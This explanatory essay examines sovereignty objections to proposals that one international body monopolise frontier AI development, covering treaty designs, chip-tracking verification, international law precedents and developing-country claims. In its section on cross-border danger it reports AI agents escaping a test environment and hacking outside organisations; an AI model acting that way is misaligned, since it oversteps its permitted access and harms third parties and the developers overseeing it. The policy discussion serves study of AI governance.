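# Sovereignty objections to giving up the national right to develop frontier AI

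## What states would be asked to give up

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the time and the very large computations that produce them. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proposed an international monopoly, in which one international body would build such systems and every state would give up building its own. A state that joined would still use AI in its hospitals, ministries and firms, but it would lose the right to develop, meaning the freedom to build frontier AI itself or let its companies build it. Objectors in developing countries and in the major powers argue that this freedom is part of national sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory and affairs, and that a share of the benefits does not replace it.

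Proposals differ a good deal in what they would ask states to give up, and some plans that people group together would require different states to give up different things. People on both sides often argue as if everyone knew what was being given up.

### Building and using

Developers create AI models through training, in which software processes enormous amounts of text, images and other data and gradually adjusts the billions of numbers (parameters) that determine a model's behaviour. Each such computation is called a training run. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

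*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) sorts the inputs to AI development into algorithms, data and compute (specialised chips and data centres). Algorithms and data are easy to copy and steal. Chips are harder to get, because a frontier project needs thousands of them and the supply chain is narrow. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Most plans for stopping a state from building frontier AI therefore rely on controlling its chips.

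Training a frontier model also costs far more than using one. Emery-Xu and colleagues estimate that the computing power behind many frontier systems cost around 100 million dollars in 2024, when a single use of a model could cost a few cents, and frontier training runs have grown since. As a result, only a few developers build these systems, though people in most of the world use them. At the end of 2026 the leading builders are American firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, followed by Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Most other states have very little of the world's compute. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough chips can download and adapt, but having a copy of one does not give a state the means to train the next generation.

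This gap is why the bargain is thinkable at all. A state can, in principle, surrender the building and keep the using.

### One builder for everyone

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a monopoly in which a single international body, governed by treaties, gathers the experts or the machines needed to develop frontier AI. The body keeps everyone else out by controlling the supply chain for advanced chips and tracking where the chips go, and it may also keep its training methods secret. Member states share in what it produces. The idea goes back to a 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under one international authority.

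Letting only an international body have enough chips to build frontier AI is attractive because it requires less intrusive monitoring. If states keep large data centres under an agreed limit, somebody has to check what each centre is computing, whereas under this arrangement it is mostly enough to know where the chips are. States could still do much of the work at home, such as writing code and analysing data, so long as nobody could finish a frontier system without the body's machines.

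States might also stop developing frontier AI without a ban. If the advantages of scale keep growing, a few rich members, such as the United States and the European Union, could pool their resources and pull so far ahead that rivals would stop trying. Those rivals would keep the right to develop frontier AI but no longer find it worth exercising, which some governments may like even less than a ban.

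Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a state or group of states might take control of the body and shut the others out of the benefits. They expect the states of the Global South to hesitate before trusting developed nations with such power. Their suggested safeguards include training runs that start only when several major powers each turn a key, and a site exposed enough that a major power could destroy it with a conventional strike. The second safeguard gives no protection to a country without long-range missiles, such as Ghana.

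*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an earlier and stricter design. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches or beats people at most valuable work. The consortium would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train a model above a set amount of computation, for which the paper suggests 10^24 FLOP (a million billion billion operations). Each signatory would order the cloud-computing companies on its territory to block larger runs, and signatories would check on one another. They would also keep a directory of chips and refuse to sell chips, blueprints and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or cheated. The plan relies on there being few actors to control. Compute researcher Lennart Heim estimated at the time that fewer than 100, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips for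 a leading model. The limit would have to fall over time because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, combines the same consortium with a global cap on compute and presents the result as democratic oversight of a dangerous technology.

Members would first receive scientific results, such as medical ones, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. Later they would receive a share of the profits from general-purpose systems, if the consortium ever judged those safe. But Hausenloy and colleagues recognize that letting every country in makes secrets hard to keep, so they propose "broad participation in the moratorium, but narrow participation in the most advanced research". Most members would therefore have to accept the ban and wait for results from a laboratory in which few or none of their own scientists work. The proposal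 sets aside whether governments would agree to this.

### Clubs and bans

Two other arrangements get mixed up with the monopoly, and objections to one do not always carry over to another.

In a non-proliferation club, a few states keep the technology and the rest agree, or are forced, to go without it. Emery-Xu and colleagues model their version on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The states that keep the technology accept some norms of use among themselves, and the others get economic compensation, perhaps with access to AI through an interface that lets them query a model without possessing it. They doubt that such a regime could avoid dividing the world into haves and have-nots. A monopoly would take the most from the United States and China, which have frontier developers to lose, whereas a club would let those two keep their developers and exclude everyone else.

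A club also does not need the consent of the states it excludes. *International Governance*, a textbook chapter on the subject, cites the American export controls as an existing example. Since October 2022 the United States, with help from the Netherlands and Japan, has tried to cut China off from advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The motive seems to have been weapons and economic rivalry much more than safety. Critics call such controls discriminatory, which is plainly true in the sense that they treat countries differently. The objection is weaker against a monopoly in which no state builds for itself, but it applies fully if someone captures the monopoly, because it would then be a club.

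Finally, a prohibition would bar everyone, including an international body, from building frontier AI. The most detailed draft available suggests that this would be far from the gentlest option for sovereignty, even though the same limit would apply to everyone and no new power would emerge.

### What a prohibition would forbid at home

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a complete treaty text. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like present methods. On their estimate an American halt would buy about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint halt by the two countries would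 hold for perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. Hence they want a treaty that reaches every country. A state that joined could not do the following on its own territory:

- train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or spend more than 10^23 FLOP on further training of an old one;
- train with more than 10^22 FLOP until it has opened its code and data to the treaty's technical body and inspectors from both the United States and China, standing in the building, have approved the run in writing;
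- keep linked chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, anywhere except in a declared site under continuous monitoring;
- make AI chips in a factory that the technical body cannot monitor;
- fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, a category that can include better training methods and more efficient chips;
- keep inspectors out of a suspected site for more than 24 hours once the treaty's Executive Council has called for an inspection.

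Sixteen H100s, running well, need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so a hobbyist or a small laboratory could do modest work without being monitored but would find it impractical to reach the forbidden level. States would also keep existing AI services, and the draft encourages research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

Still, the upper limit is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the limit for its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. A middle-sized country's national model project could be illegal even if it were nowhere near the frontier.

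The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. Its members can amend the treaty by agreement, while other parties can only submit recommendations. A state may leave on 12 months' notice, but in that time it must send abroad or permanently disable its larger chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it remains subject to what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from sabotage of computers to military strikes on AI hardware and can also be used against states that never joined. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as a reflection of who already holds power over AI, and they describe their numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise. The ban would place the same limits on what all states may build, but would give them very unequal power to change or enforce the rules.

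A monopoly would also need many of these measures. MAGIC has the same 10^24 threshold, a similar register of chips and the same refusal to sell to outsiders. It would add a laboratory and a promise to share.

### The legal starting point

No treaty grants states a right to develop AI, whereas Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty affirms an "inalienable right" to the peaceful use of nuclear energy. A government that claims a right to develop AI has to rely on the general principle that a state may do whatever international law does not forbid.

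The usual authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927. The French steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule that allowed the prosecution. The Permanent Court of International Justice, forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that France had to show that a rule prohibited it: "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed."

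The 1927 *Lotus* judgment is contested authority for the principle that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. The judges split six to six, and the president cast the deciding vote. The case concerned criminal jurisdiction after a shipping accident, which is very different from a technology that might endanger people everywhere. Some jurists also reject the principle itself. In the International Court's 2010 proceedings on Kosovo's declaration of independence, Judge Bruno Simma objected that the law may be silent on a matter without permitting it. For military AI, the Court's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States* offers stronger support, since it found no rules limiting a sovereign state's armaments except those that the state has accepted. States still have general duties, such as the duty not to knowingly let their territory be used to injure other states. But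 under current law, they seem to be free to train frontier models.

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), distinguished two meanings of the word "right". A person has a liberty to do something when she has no duty not to do it, and a claim when somebody else owes her a duty. The national right to develop frontier AI is a liberty. Kenya is free to build a frontier model, but nobody has a duty to supply it with chips. Export controls can therefore make this right useless in practice without violating it, although trade treaties may still protect particular sales.

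A liberty usually comes with some protection. Other states may refuse to help a state develop AI, but the United Nations Charter forbids them to bomb its data centres. The Protective Actions in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would remove that protection, but it is doubtful that they could lawfully do so for a state that never signed. A treaty cannot take away the rights of states that haven't joined it, and the Charter's exception for self-defence applies to an armed attack, which a training run is not.

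Seen this way, a monopoly offers states an exchange. They give up a liberty and receive a claim on what the international body produces. For a state that could never have used the liberty, this may be a very good trade. But a liberty needs nobody's cooperation to stay in force, whereas a claim is worth only as much as the willingness of others to honour it, and most of the objectors start from some version of that worry:

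- Governments of developing countries appeal to the Right to Development, a human right that the UN General Assembly proclaimed in 1986 (and a different thing from the right to develop AI), and say that a ban on building would fix their technological dependence for good.
- Defenders of smaller languages and cultures fear that a single builder would decide whose speech and values the systems carry.
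- The frontier states, chiefly the United States and China, would be surrendering a lead that they already hold, and they object on grounds of strategic advantage.
- Realist scholars of international relations argue from self-help, the principle that a state must see to its own security because no higher authority reliably will.
- Middle powers, which have wealth, talent or industry that matter to AI but no leading developer, have reason to fear capture by the states that do.
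- Advocates of self-government object that decisions about a technology this important would pass to officials whom no electorate can remove.

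## The case for giving up the right

Supporters of an international monopoly accept that states would lose something by joining. But they think the right to develop frontier AI protects a state much less than it seems to, because every other state has it too, and that governments would gain more by giving it up together than by each keeping it.

### Danger from abroad

If Kenya keeps its right to build frontier AI, the United States, China and every unfriendly government keep theirs too. If a company in California then loses control of a system, or criminals use one to attack hospital networks, Kenyans may suffer even though their government had no say in whether anyone built it. Kenya's own right to build doesn't protect them from this. Only a rule that binds other countries would help, and those countries are unlikely to accept one that exempts Kenya.

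In September 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote that safeguards will require international cooperation because the risks cross borders (*Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, The Straits Times). That July, AI agents at OpenAI (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had also hacked outside organisations during tests. These incidents were far from a catastrophe and are weak evidence of how likely one is, but they show that a developer's mistake can hurt people who have nothing to do with the developer. Those people could be in another country, since an attack over the internet is about as easy across a border as within one.

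The United States and China are harder to persuade because they would be giving up a real lead. Lord Hunt, a former British minister, argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that racing endangers the leaders too. He worries that governments could lose control of military systems with embedded AI. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that even a brilliant solution to the control problem would not be enough, because without government action nobody could stop a different company or country from rushing ahead. How much these arguments sway a government probably depends on whether it expects to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state unsure of its chances will want limits on the race, to make losing less harmful, and will want them less as it grows confident.

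These are good arguments for limiting everyone, but weaker ones for having a single builder. A prohibition would also bind every rival, and an accident in an international laboratory could cross borders as easily as one in California. The usual reply is that a single laboratory has nobody to race. Lennart Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes companies that want, or claim to want, to slow down but don't because a competitor would overtake them. A single project could spend as long on safety as its members thought right. This reply seems correct as long as nobody outside the project is close behind.

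### What the calls of 2026 ask for

Most of the people who made this argument in public in 2026 asked for something other than a monopoly:

- In February, Hunt asked Britain to lead the way to an international moratorium on superintelligence, which is a halt.
- In June, Miotti asked for an international prohibition on superintelligence, with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation to deter states outside the agreement. This is also a halt.
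- On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, with the support of about twenty countries and the European Commission. It calls for testing before release, common standards and work towards an international institution that could verify compliance. It asks for neither a halt nor a single developer.
- On 24 September, Anthony Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asked every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and halt the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, and his demand is for a partial halt, country by country.
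- On 29 September, civil society groups called for an immediate moratorium on developing, financing and selling frontier AI, and for talks on a binding agreement. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the number of signatories. This is a halt with conditions for ending it.

None of the five calls for a single developer. Miotti's 2026 essay leaves the idea out, even though in 2023 he co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, which called for one.

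Finland and Norway have called for an international body to oversee AI development. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists Kenya and South Africa among the supporters, so some governments outside the rich world do want some form of international control. The United States and China did not join the call.

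The civil society statement reprinted in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) sets five conditions for lifting the moratorium: independent certification of models, disclosure of safety spending and incidents, checks on human rights and environmental harm, a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, and strict limits in critical sectors such as health and finance. Several of these are duties for companies, so the signatories evidently expect multiple developers to resume work under supervision, rather than a monopoly.

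A halt can still lead to a single AI project. Finke points out that one of the conditions Scher and colleagues set for lifting their ban is the existence of a globally monitored AI project, and assumes that the old limits would still bind everyone else. A government could therefore agree to a pause and learn some years later that only a single laboratory would be freed from those limits.

### Fewer inspectors

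Anyone who prefers a monopoly to national programmes under agreed limits needs a further reason, and the best one available concerns inspection. Inspectors who can enter any data centre and examine what it is doing are themselves a serious loss of sovereignty. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a monopoly would need less of this. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A limit works only if other states can discover cheating, and stop it, before it changes the balance of power. With AI, one successful breach might give the cheat such an advantage that nobody could retaliate.
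2. If states keep their large data centres, permitted and forbidden work can happen on the same machines, so inspectors have to look inside the computations.
3. The more the inspectors find out, the more the state has to fear from their visit. Counting the shells in a magazine leaves them as useful as before, but a cyberweapon is often worthless once a rival has seen it.
4. Great powers will therefore refuse close inspection, and loose inspection will miss the cheats.
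5. A monopoly avoids the dilemma, because inspectors can follow chips from the factory to the data centre without reading anybody's code.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, the atomic plan behind the idea, reached the same conclusion about uranium. It saw no prospect of security in a system of inspection and policing, which it expected to fail because of endless quarrels over which nuclear work was acceptable. It proposed that an international authority control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. If only the authority may mine uranium, any national uranium mine is a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

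The claim that great powers refuse inspection depends heavily on the qualification that the weapon has no substitute. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since 1868 and found none in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful weapon that had no substitute. The great powers gave up biological weapons in 1972, but they had nuclear ones, and the treaty has no inspectors. However, the list also includes the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has an intrusive inspection system and binds the United States, Russia and China, so great powers do sometimes let inspectors in. The historical record is no better for monopolies, since the 1946 plan failed.

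The chips pose a bigger problem. Running AI for a whole country's hospitals, firms and ministries also takes large data centres, with much the same hardware as those that train frontier models. If states keep these centres, inspectors again have to find out what they compute. If the international body runs them instead, states lose control over using AI as well as the right to build it. Emery-Xu and colleagues raise a similar problem for non-proliferation clubs, arguing that restrictions become very hard to sustain if the chips that keep an economy going are also good enough for advanced AI, and this applies equally to a monopoly.

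They also concede that inspectors would have to track smaller and smaller groups of chips as algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that in computer vision, better algorithms halve the computation needed about every six months. And they accept that if fairly modest AI can help somebody make biological weapons, which they think likely, a monopoly at the frontier would need a worldwide inspection system as well. A monopoly probably means less intrusive inspection as long as dangerous AI takes far more chips than ordinary AI, but this advantage shrinks as that gap closes.

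### A vote in place of an unused right

Supporters offer a simpler bargain to states without frontier AI. Most governments would give up a right they cannot use, and in return they would get a say in how frontier AI develops, which they now barely have. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 and the European Union 5, leaving about 5 per cent for everyone else. Volker Türk, the United Nations' human rights chief, complained in September 2026 that humanity relies almost entirely on a few powerful companies to make the right choices, as The Straits Times reported in *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*.

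Earlier that year, the American government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic had to switch the models off. The newsletter Digital Watch concluded that foreign users, even allied institutions, could lose access overnight because of a decision in Washington. The users' governments all had the right to develop frontier AI at the time, but that right did not protect the users' access.

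Small states are much less certain to get a vote worth having. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, only the United States and China sit on the council at the start, and major powers would hold the keys that Emery-Xu and colleagues propose. A small state could easily exchange a useless right for a seat in an assembly that decides nothing, or a vote in a body that a great power later comes to control. Supporters who rely on this argument would have to write the voting rules into the treaty before anyone signed.

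Some states also have an alternative. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) describes the choice that most governments seem to face: adopt foreign systems and depend on whoever controls them, or hold back and risk falling behind for good. It recommends that mid-sized economies instead pool their compute, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models together. The Paris Peace Forum proposes the same plan and counts towards it more than 20 billion euros of European computing centres, some existing and some planned. States need the right to develop frontier AI to carry out this plan. Germany can do little with that right alone but might do a good deal with it alongside France and Canada, so the right still has value to Germany. Laos has no such prospect, so giving up the right looks like a much better bargain for Laos.

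### Consent as a use of sovereignty

Supporters also make a legal argument that a state exercises its sovereignty, rather than losing it, when it binds itself by treaty. The classic authority is the *Wimbledon* case of 1923. In March 1921 the steamship Wimbledon was carrying munitions to Danzig for Poland, which was still formally at war with Soviet Russia. Germany cited its neutrality and refused to let the ship through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to the ships of all nations at peace with Germany. Germany argued that it could not have signed away its sovereign right to stay neutral. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against it and declined to regard such a promise as an abandonment of sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty."

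This is surely right, though incomplete. A state that could never limit its own future conduct could not make treaties, and would be less capable as a result. So if Brazil ratified a monopoly treaty under its own constitution, nobody could say that the monopoly had taken Brazil's right illegally.

The *Wimbledon* case is a rather awkward authority against the complaint that consent came under pressure. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in June 1919 because the Allies had threatened to resume the war, and the Court still held Germany to its signature. The law has since become stricter. Under Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the United Nations Charter. At the conference that adopted the convention, nineteen states, most of them African and Asian, tried to add economic and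 political pressure to the article. Western governments resisted, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure.

Under that distinction, a treaty that a government signed under threat of missile strikes on its data centres would probably be void, while one it signed because it could not otherwise get chips would probably be valid. MAGIC envisages refusing chips to outsiders in just this way, and Finke also expects the first signatories to press others to join. Supporters can reply that pressure is an ordinary part of diplomacy, and that a state which stays out may be endangering everyone else. That may be true, but the justification would then rest on the danger, and consent would add little to it.

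Later generations never consented to giving up the right. They didn't consent to constitutions or public debts either, but voters can amend a constitution. Many arms treaties deal with this by letting states leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, all included in Finke's survey, allow a party to withdraw, usually at a few months' notice, if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. If a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention lets a state withdraw only if every party agrees, if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, or on a few narrow grounds such as an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that the parties could extend by two years, with a right to withdraw at four months' notice. The fastest anyone has built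 a frontier data centre is about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

A monopoly makes leaving difficult, and no treaty clause can fix that. If only the international body had trained frontier models for twenty years, a departing state would regain its legal freedom to develop them but would have few of the machines it needed, and perhaps none of the engineers. The best reply is that doing nothing can also bind later generations. Türk wrote of irreversible change that would affect generations to come, and no later electorate could reverse an extinction. Again, this reply is only as strong as the case that the danger is real.

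### Sovereignty against other aims

Most supporters never specify how much sovereignty they would give up for safety. Finke at least ranks sovereignty against other aims, in a July 2026 paper on when states that have capped AI training should loosen the cap. In judging possible conditions for loosening it, Finke ranks accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real danger) first, preservation of sovereignty second, and verifiability and precedent below both.

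The order rests on Finke's assumption that the signatories regard AI as about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s, when President Kennedy reportedly thought that the Cuban Missile Crisis had carried at least a one-in-three chance of nuclear war. Finke expects governments to give less weight to sovereignty, verifiability and precedent the more firmly they believe in a danger of that size. The evidence is that states accepted IAEA inspections that they might otherwise have found expensive or hard to reconcile with sovereignty.

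Finke defends the assumption by pointing out that leading AI figures in the United States and China have signed a statement comparing the risks, and by arguing that states willing to negotiate a limit would probably share that view. The second argument leaves out the governments that object most, because they may never agree to negotiate. The ranking is also Finke's own judgement of what states would want, and is not based on asking them.

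Even on this assumption, sovereignty remains near the top, partly because a state that feels too tightly bound is more likely to cheat. Finke rates a global AI project as low on preserving sovereignty as a ban with no condition for ending it. The project might become powerful compared with any single member, and Finke thinks few governments would normally set out to create such a thing.

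## Developing countries and the claim to technology

For more than sixty years, governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America have argued at the United Nations that a country is not fully independent if it has to buy its technology on whatever terms foreigners offer. They have won large majorities for resolutions that support at least part of this view. Objections to an international monopoly on behalf of developing countries can draw on those resolutions, so it matters how much the resolutions actually commit states to do.

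### From oil wells to technology

The sovereignty argument began with mines and oil. In 1952 Chile proposed that the right of peoples to govern themselves should include permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth, according to the United Nations' drafting history, *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*. The General Assembly agreed after ten years of committee work, in *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1803 (XVII)* of December 1962. Under this resolution, a state sets the conditions for foreign investment in its mines and oilfields. It may also nationalise them in the public interest if it pays appropriate compensation under its own rules and international law.

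The UN General Assembly adopted *Permanent sovereignty over natural resources* (1962) by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. France and South Africa voted against it, the United States and Britain voted in favour, and the Soviet bloc, Burma, Cuba and Ghana abstained.

Science appears in the resolution only as information that countries might exchange. The Democratic Republic of the Congo can therefore set the terms on which foreigners mine its copper and cobalt, but it has no claim on the electronics made with those metals.

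By 1974 developing countries had a comfortable majority in the UN General Assembly, and the oil exporters had just shown that sellers of raw materials could hurt rich countries. On 1 May the Assembly called for a New International Economic Order in *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 3201 (S-VI)* (1974). According to the declaration, developing countries had 70 per cent of the world's people but only 30 per cent of its income. The declaration extended permanent sovereignty from natural resources to "all economic activities", and its principles included giving developing countries access to modern science and technology and helping them create their own. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, but several governments attached reservations, and a delegate from one of the newer states told the Assembly soon afterwards that he regretted how many there were.

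The Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States followed in December, as *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 3281 (XXIX)*. It was the project of Mexico's president, Luis Echeverría. Four of its articles bear on AI:

- Under Article 2, every state has full permanent sovereignty over all its wealth, natural resources and economic activities.
- Under Article 7, each state has the right to choose its means and goals of development, and other states have a duty to help remove obstacles.
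- Under Article 10, all states have the right to take part fully in international decisions on world economic problems and to share equitably in the benefits.
- Under Article 13, every state has the right to benefit from advances in science and technology, and all states should help developing countries to obtain modern technology and to create technology of their own.

Article 13 uses the word "should", but the drafters wrote "duty" when they meant it, as in Article 5, which forbids economic pressure against associations of commodity producers such as the oil exporters. In Hohfeld's terms, Article 13 therefore gives developing countries something that looks like a claim, but nobody owes them the matching duty.

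The Charter passed by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Luxembourg, Britain and the United States voted against it. Technology doesn't seem to have been the reason. A few days earlier, the Assembly's economic committee had voted on most of the articles separately at the request of the United States, and the minutes of the UN General Assembly's *1648th meeting* (1974) give the results. Articles 7, 10 and 13 each passed by 129 votes to none. Nine countries voted against sovereignty over all economic activities, and 16 voted against the clause that let a state settle compensation for nationalised property in its own courts. Rich countries were defending their companies' oil wells. They could accept Article 13 because it did not oblige them to hand anything over.

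### The code that governments never finished

Developing countries knew the wording was weak. In the Programme of Action that accompanied the May declaration, the UN General Assembly had asked for an international code of conduct on technology transfer, which could have replaced "should" with rules.

Governments negotiated the code in Geneva from 1978 to 1985, over six sessions of a conference run by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, wanted a binding treaty, while Western governments wanted voluntary guidelines.

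The negotiators agreed on much of the text, including a list of contract terms that the code should deal with. Such terms might forbid the buyer to do research on the technology or adapt it, require the buyer to hand over any improvements or purchase other goods as well, or stop the buyer from exporting the product. But Western negotiators wanted to condemn these terms only when they harmed competition, whereas the Group of 77 wanted to condemn them when they harmed the buyer's development. The two sides also disagreed about whether the code should cover dealings between a multinational and its own subsidiaries, and whether the buyer's country could insist on its own law and courts.

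Consultations dragged on until 1993, when the General Assembly accepted that the conditions for agreement did not exist. There are at least three plausible reasons for the failure. Most of the technology belonged to private companies, and Western governments would not promise to transfer what they did not own. The debt crisis of the 1980s left many developing countries anxious to attract foreign investors and so poorly placed to impose conditions on them. Rich countries had also found a forum that suited them better, the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization. There they obtained a 1994 agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, that strengthened the rights of technology owners and allowed trade sanctions to enforce them. TRIPS obliges rich members to encourage their companies to transfer technology to the least developed countries, but this is much less than the Group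 of 77 had wanted. Another agreement that year cancelled the compulsory technology transfer that developing countries had won in the law governing seabed mining.

An international monopoly would avoid the ownership problem. The international body would own its models, so no company in California could refuse to license them, and members could write fair contract terms into the founding treaty. But the body would have a different reason to withhold technology. If its laboratory keeps its methods secret for safety, as in the MAGIC design, it can't also teach them to 190 governments.

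### A right of people

The last of the main texts is the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986). Article 1 entitles individuals and peoples to take part in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. States have the right and the duty to make suitable national policies. Article 4 calls for international cooperation to give developing countries "appropriate means and facilities", but the declaration does not mention technology.

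The Declaration on the Right to Development was adopted by 146 votes to 1, with 8 abstentions, according to the law professor Surya Subedi's commentary of the same name for the UN's legal library. The United States voted against it. Britain, West Germany, Japan, Israel and four Nordic countries abstained.

Subedi reads the declaration as giving the right mainly to individuals and peoples and placing the duties mainly on the state, although it may be possible to read states as holders of the right too. This makes the declaration slightly awkward for a government to invoke. Under Subedi's reading, Malawi's government would have to argue that a monopoly harms Malawians, and a Malawian whose clinic gets a good diagnostic system may not care who trained it. But the entitlement to contribute to development suggests more than receiving finished products.

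The right to development has had its clearest legal effect in Africa, where the 1981 African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights made it binding on the states that joined. In 2010 the African Commission, which supervises the charter, found that Kenya had violated the right by evicting the Endorois, a pastoral people, from their land around Lake Bogoria to make a game reserve. The Endorois brought the case against their own government, and the ruling did not require any foreign country to share anything.

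### What the texts are worth in law

General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, but a resolution can still matter legally if it records a rule that states already accept as law, or if states later accept the rule. When they assess a resolution, judges also look at who voted for it.

In 1977 the French arbitrator René-Jean Dupuy had to decide which UN resolutions carried legal weight in a dispute between Libya and two American oil companies whose concessions it had nationalised. He held that the 1962 resolution reflected customary law, because both developing countries and most of the rich, capital-exporting ones had voted for it. He refused to give the same weight to the 1974 Charter's article on nationalisation, because the capital-exporting countries had rejected it. In 2005 the International Court of Justice also called permanent sovereignty over natural resources a principle of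 customary law, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Uganda.

The strongest of these rules concerns natural resources and has almost no useful application to AI. Article 13 of the Charter has wide support, but it is worded only as what states "should" do, and even universal acceptance would not make that an obligation. The 1986 declaration isn't binding either, and Subedi notes that it leaves the resulting obligations unclear.

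Supporters of the Right to Development are trying to make it binding through a draft covenant, which would also spell out the duties of the states that joined (Mussi, 2026, *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development*). In November 2024 an Assembly committee took note of the plan to negotiate the covenant, by 129 votes to 25 with 30 abstentions, according to the Third World Network, a campaigning research group. Even if the Assembly adopts the covenant, it will bind only the countries that ratify it, and the United States, which has opposed the right since 1986, is very unlikely to do so.

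One relevant treaty already in force is the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966, which has more than 170 parties. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Article 15 gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, but it does not give states a right to build the technology themselves.

### The same claim, made for AI

In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic attended a UN Security Council session on AI. The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Council that developing countries must not become "mere users" of technology designed by others, or simply receive standards they had not adequately helped to shape. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports her remarks and those of several other leaders. John Briceño,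 the prime minister of Belize, said AI could improve public services if governed well, but could leave developing countries dependent on foreign technologies and rules if governed badly. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the Assembly's general debate, counted 128 delegations that had raised AI, up from 5 four years earlier.

Wagner makes two complaints, one about who makes the technology and the other about who makes the rules. A remedy for one may do nothing for the other, since seats on a standards committee, for example, won't give Congo any engineers.

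The Group of 77 has put more weight on capacity. In September 2025 Iraq, speaking for the group and China, asked for meaningful steps to reduce the gaps between countries in AI infrastructure, technical capacity and skills, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*, an analysis from an American think tank. Similar demands come from the South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation whose members are developing countries. One of its officers, Uribe Terán (2025), in *The AI Race*, warns that countries short of infrastructure and skills could end up on the margins. He wants international cooperation that uses what developing countries can contribute as well as addressing what they need. He also describes a speech in which India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for open-source systems and for technology rooted in local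 ecosystems. India has more reason than most to talk like this, since it has the engineers to do something about it. (A United Nations expert body on the Right to Development also put AI and cultural rights on its agenda in April 2026.)

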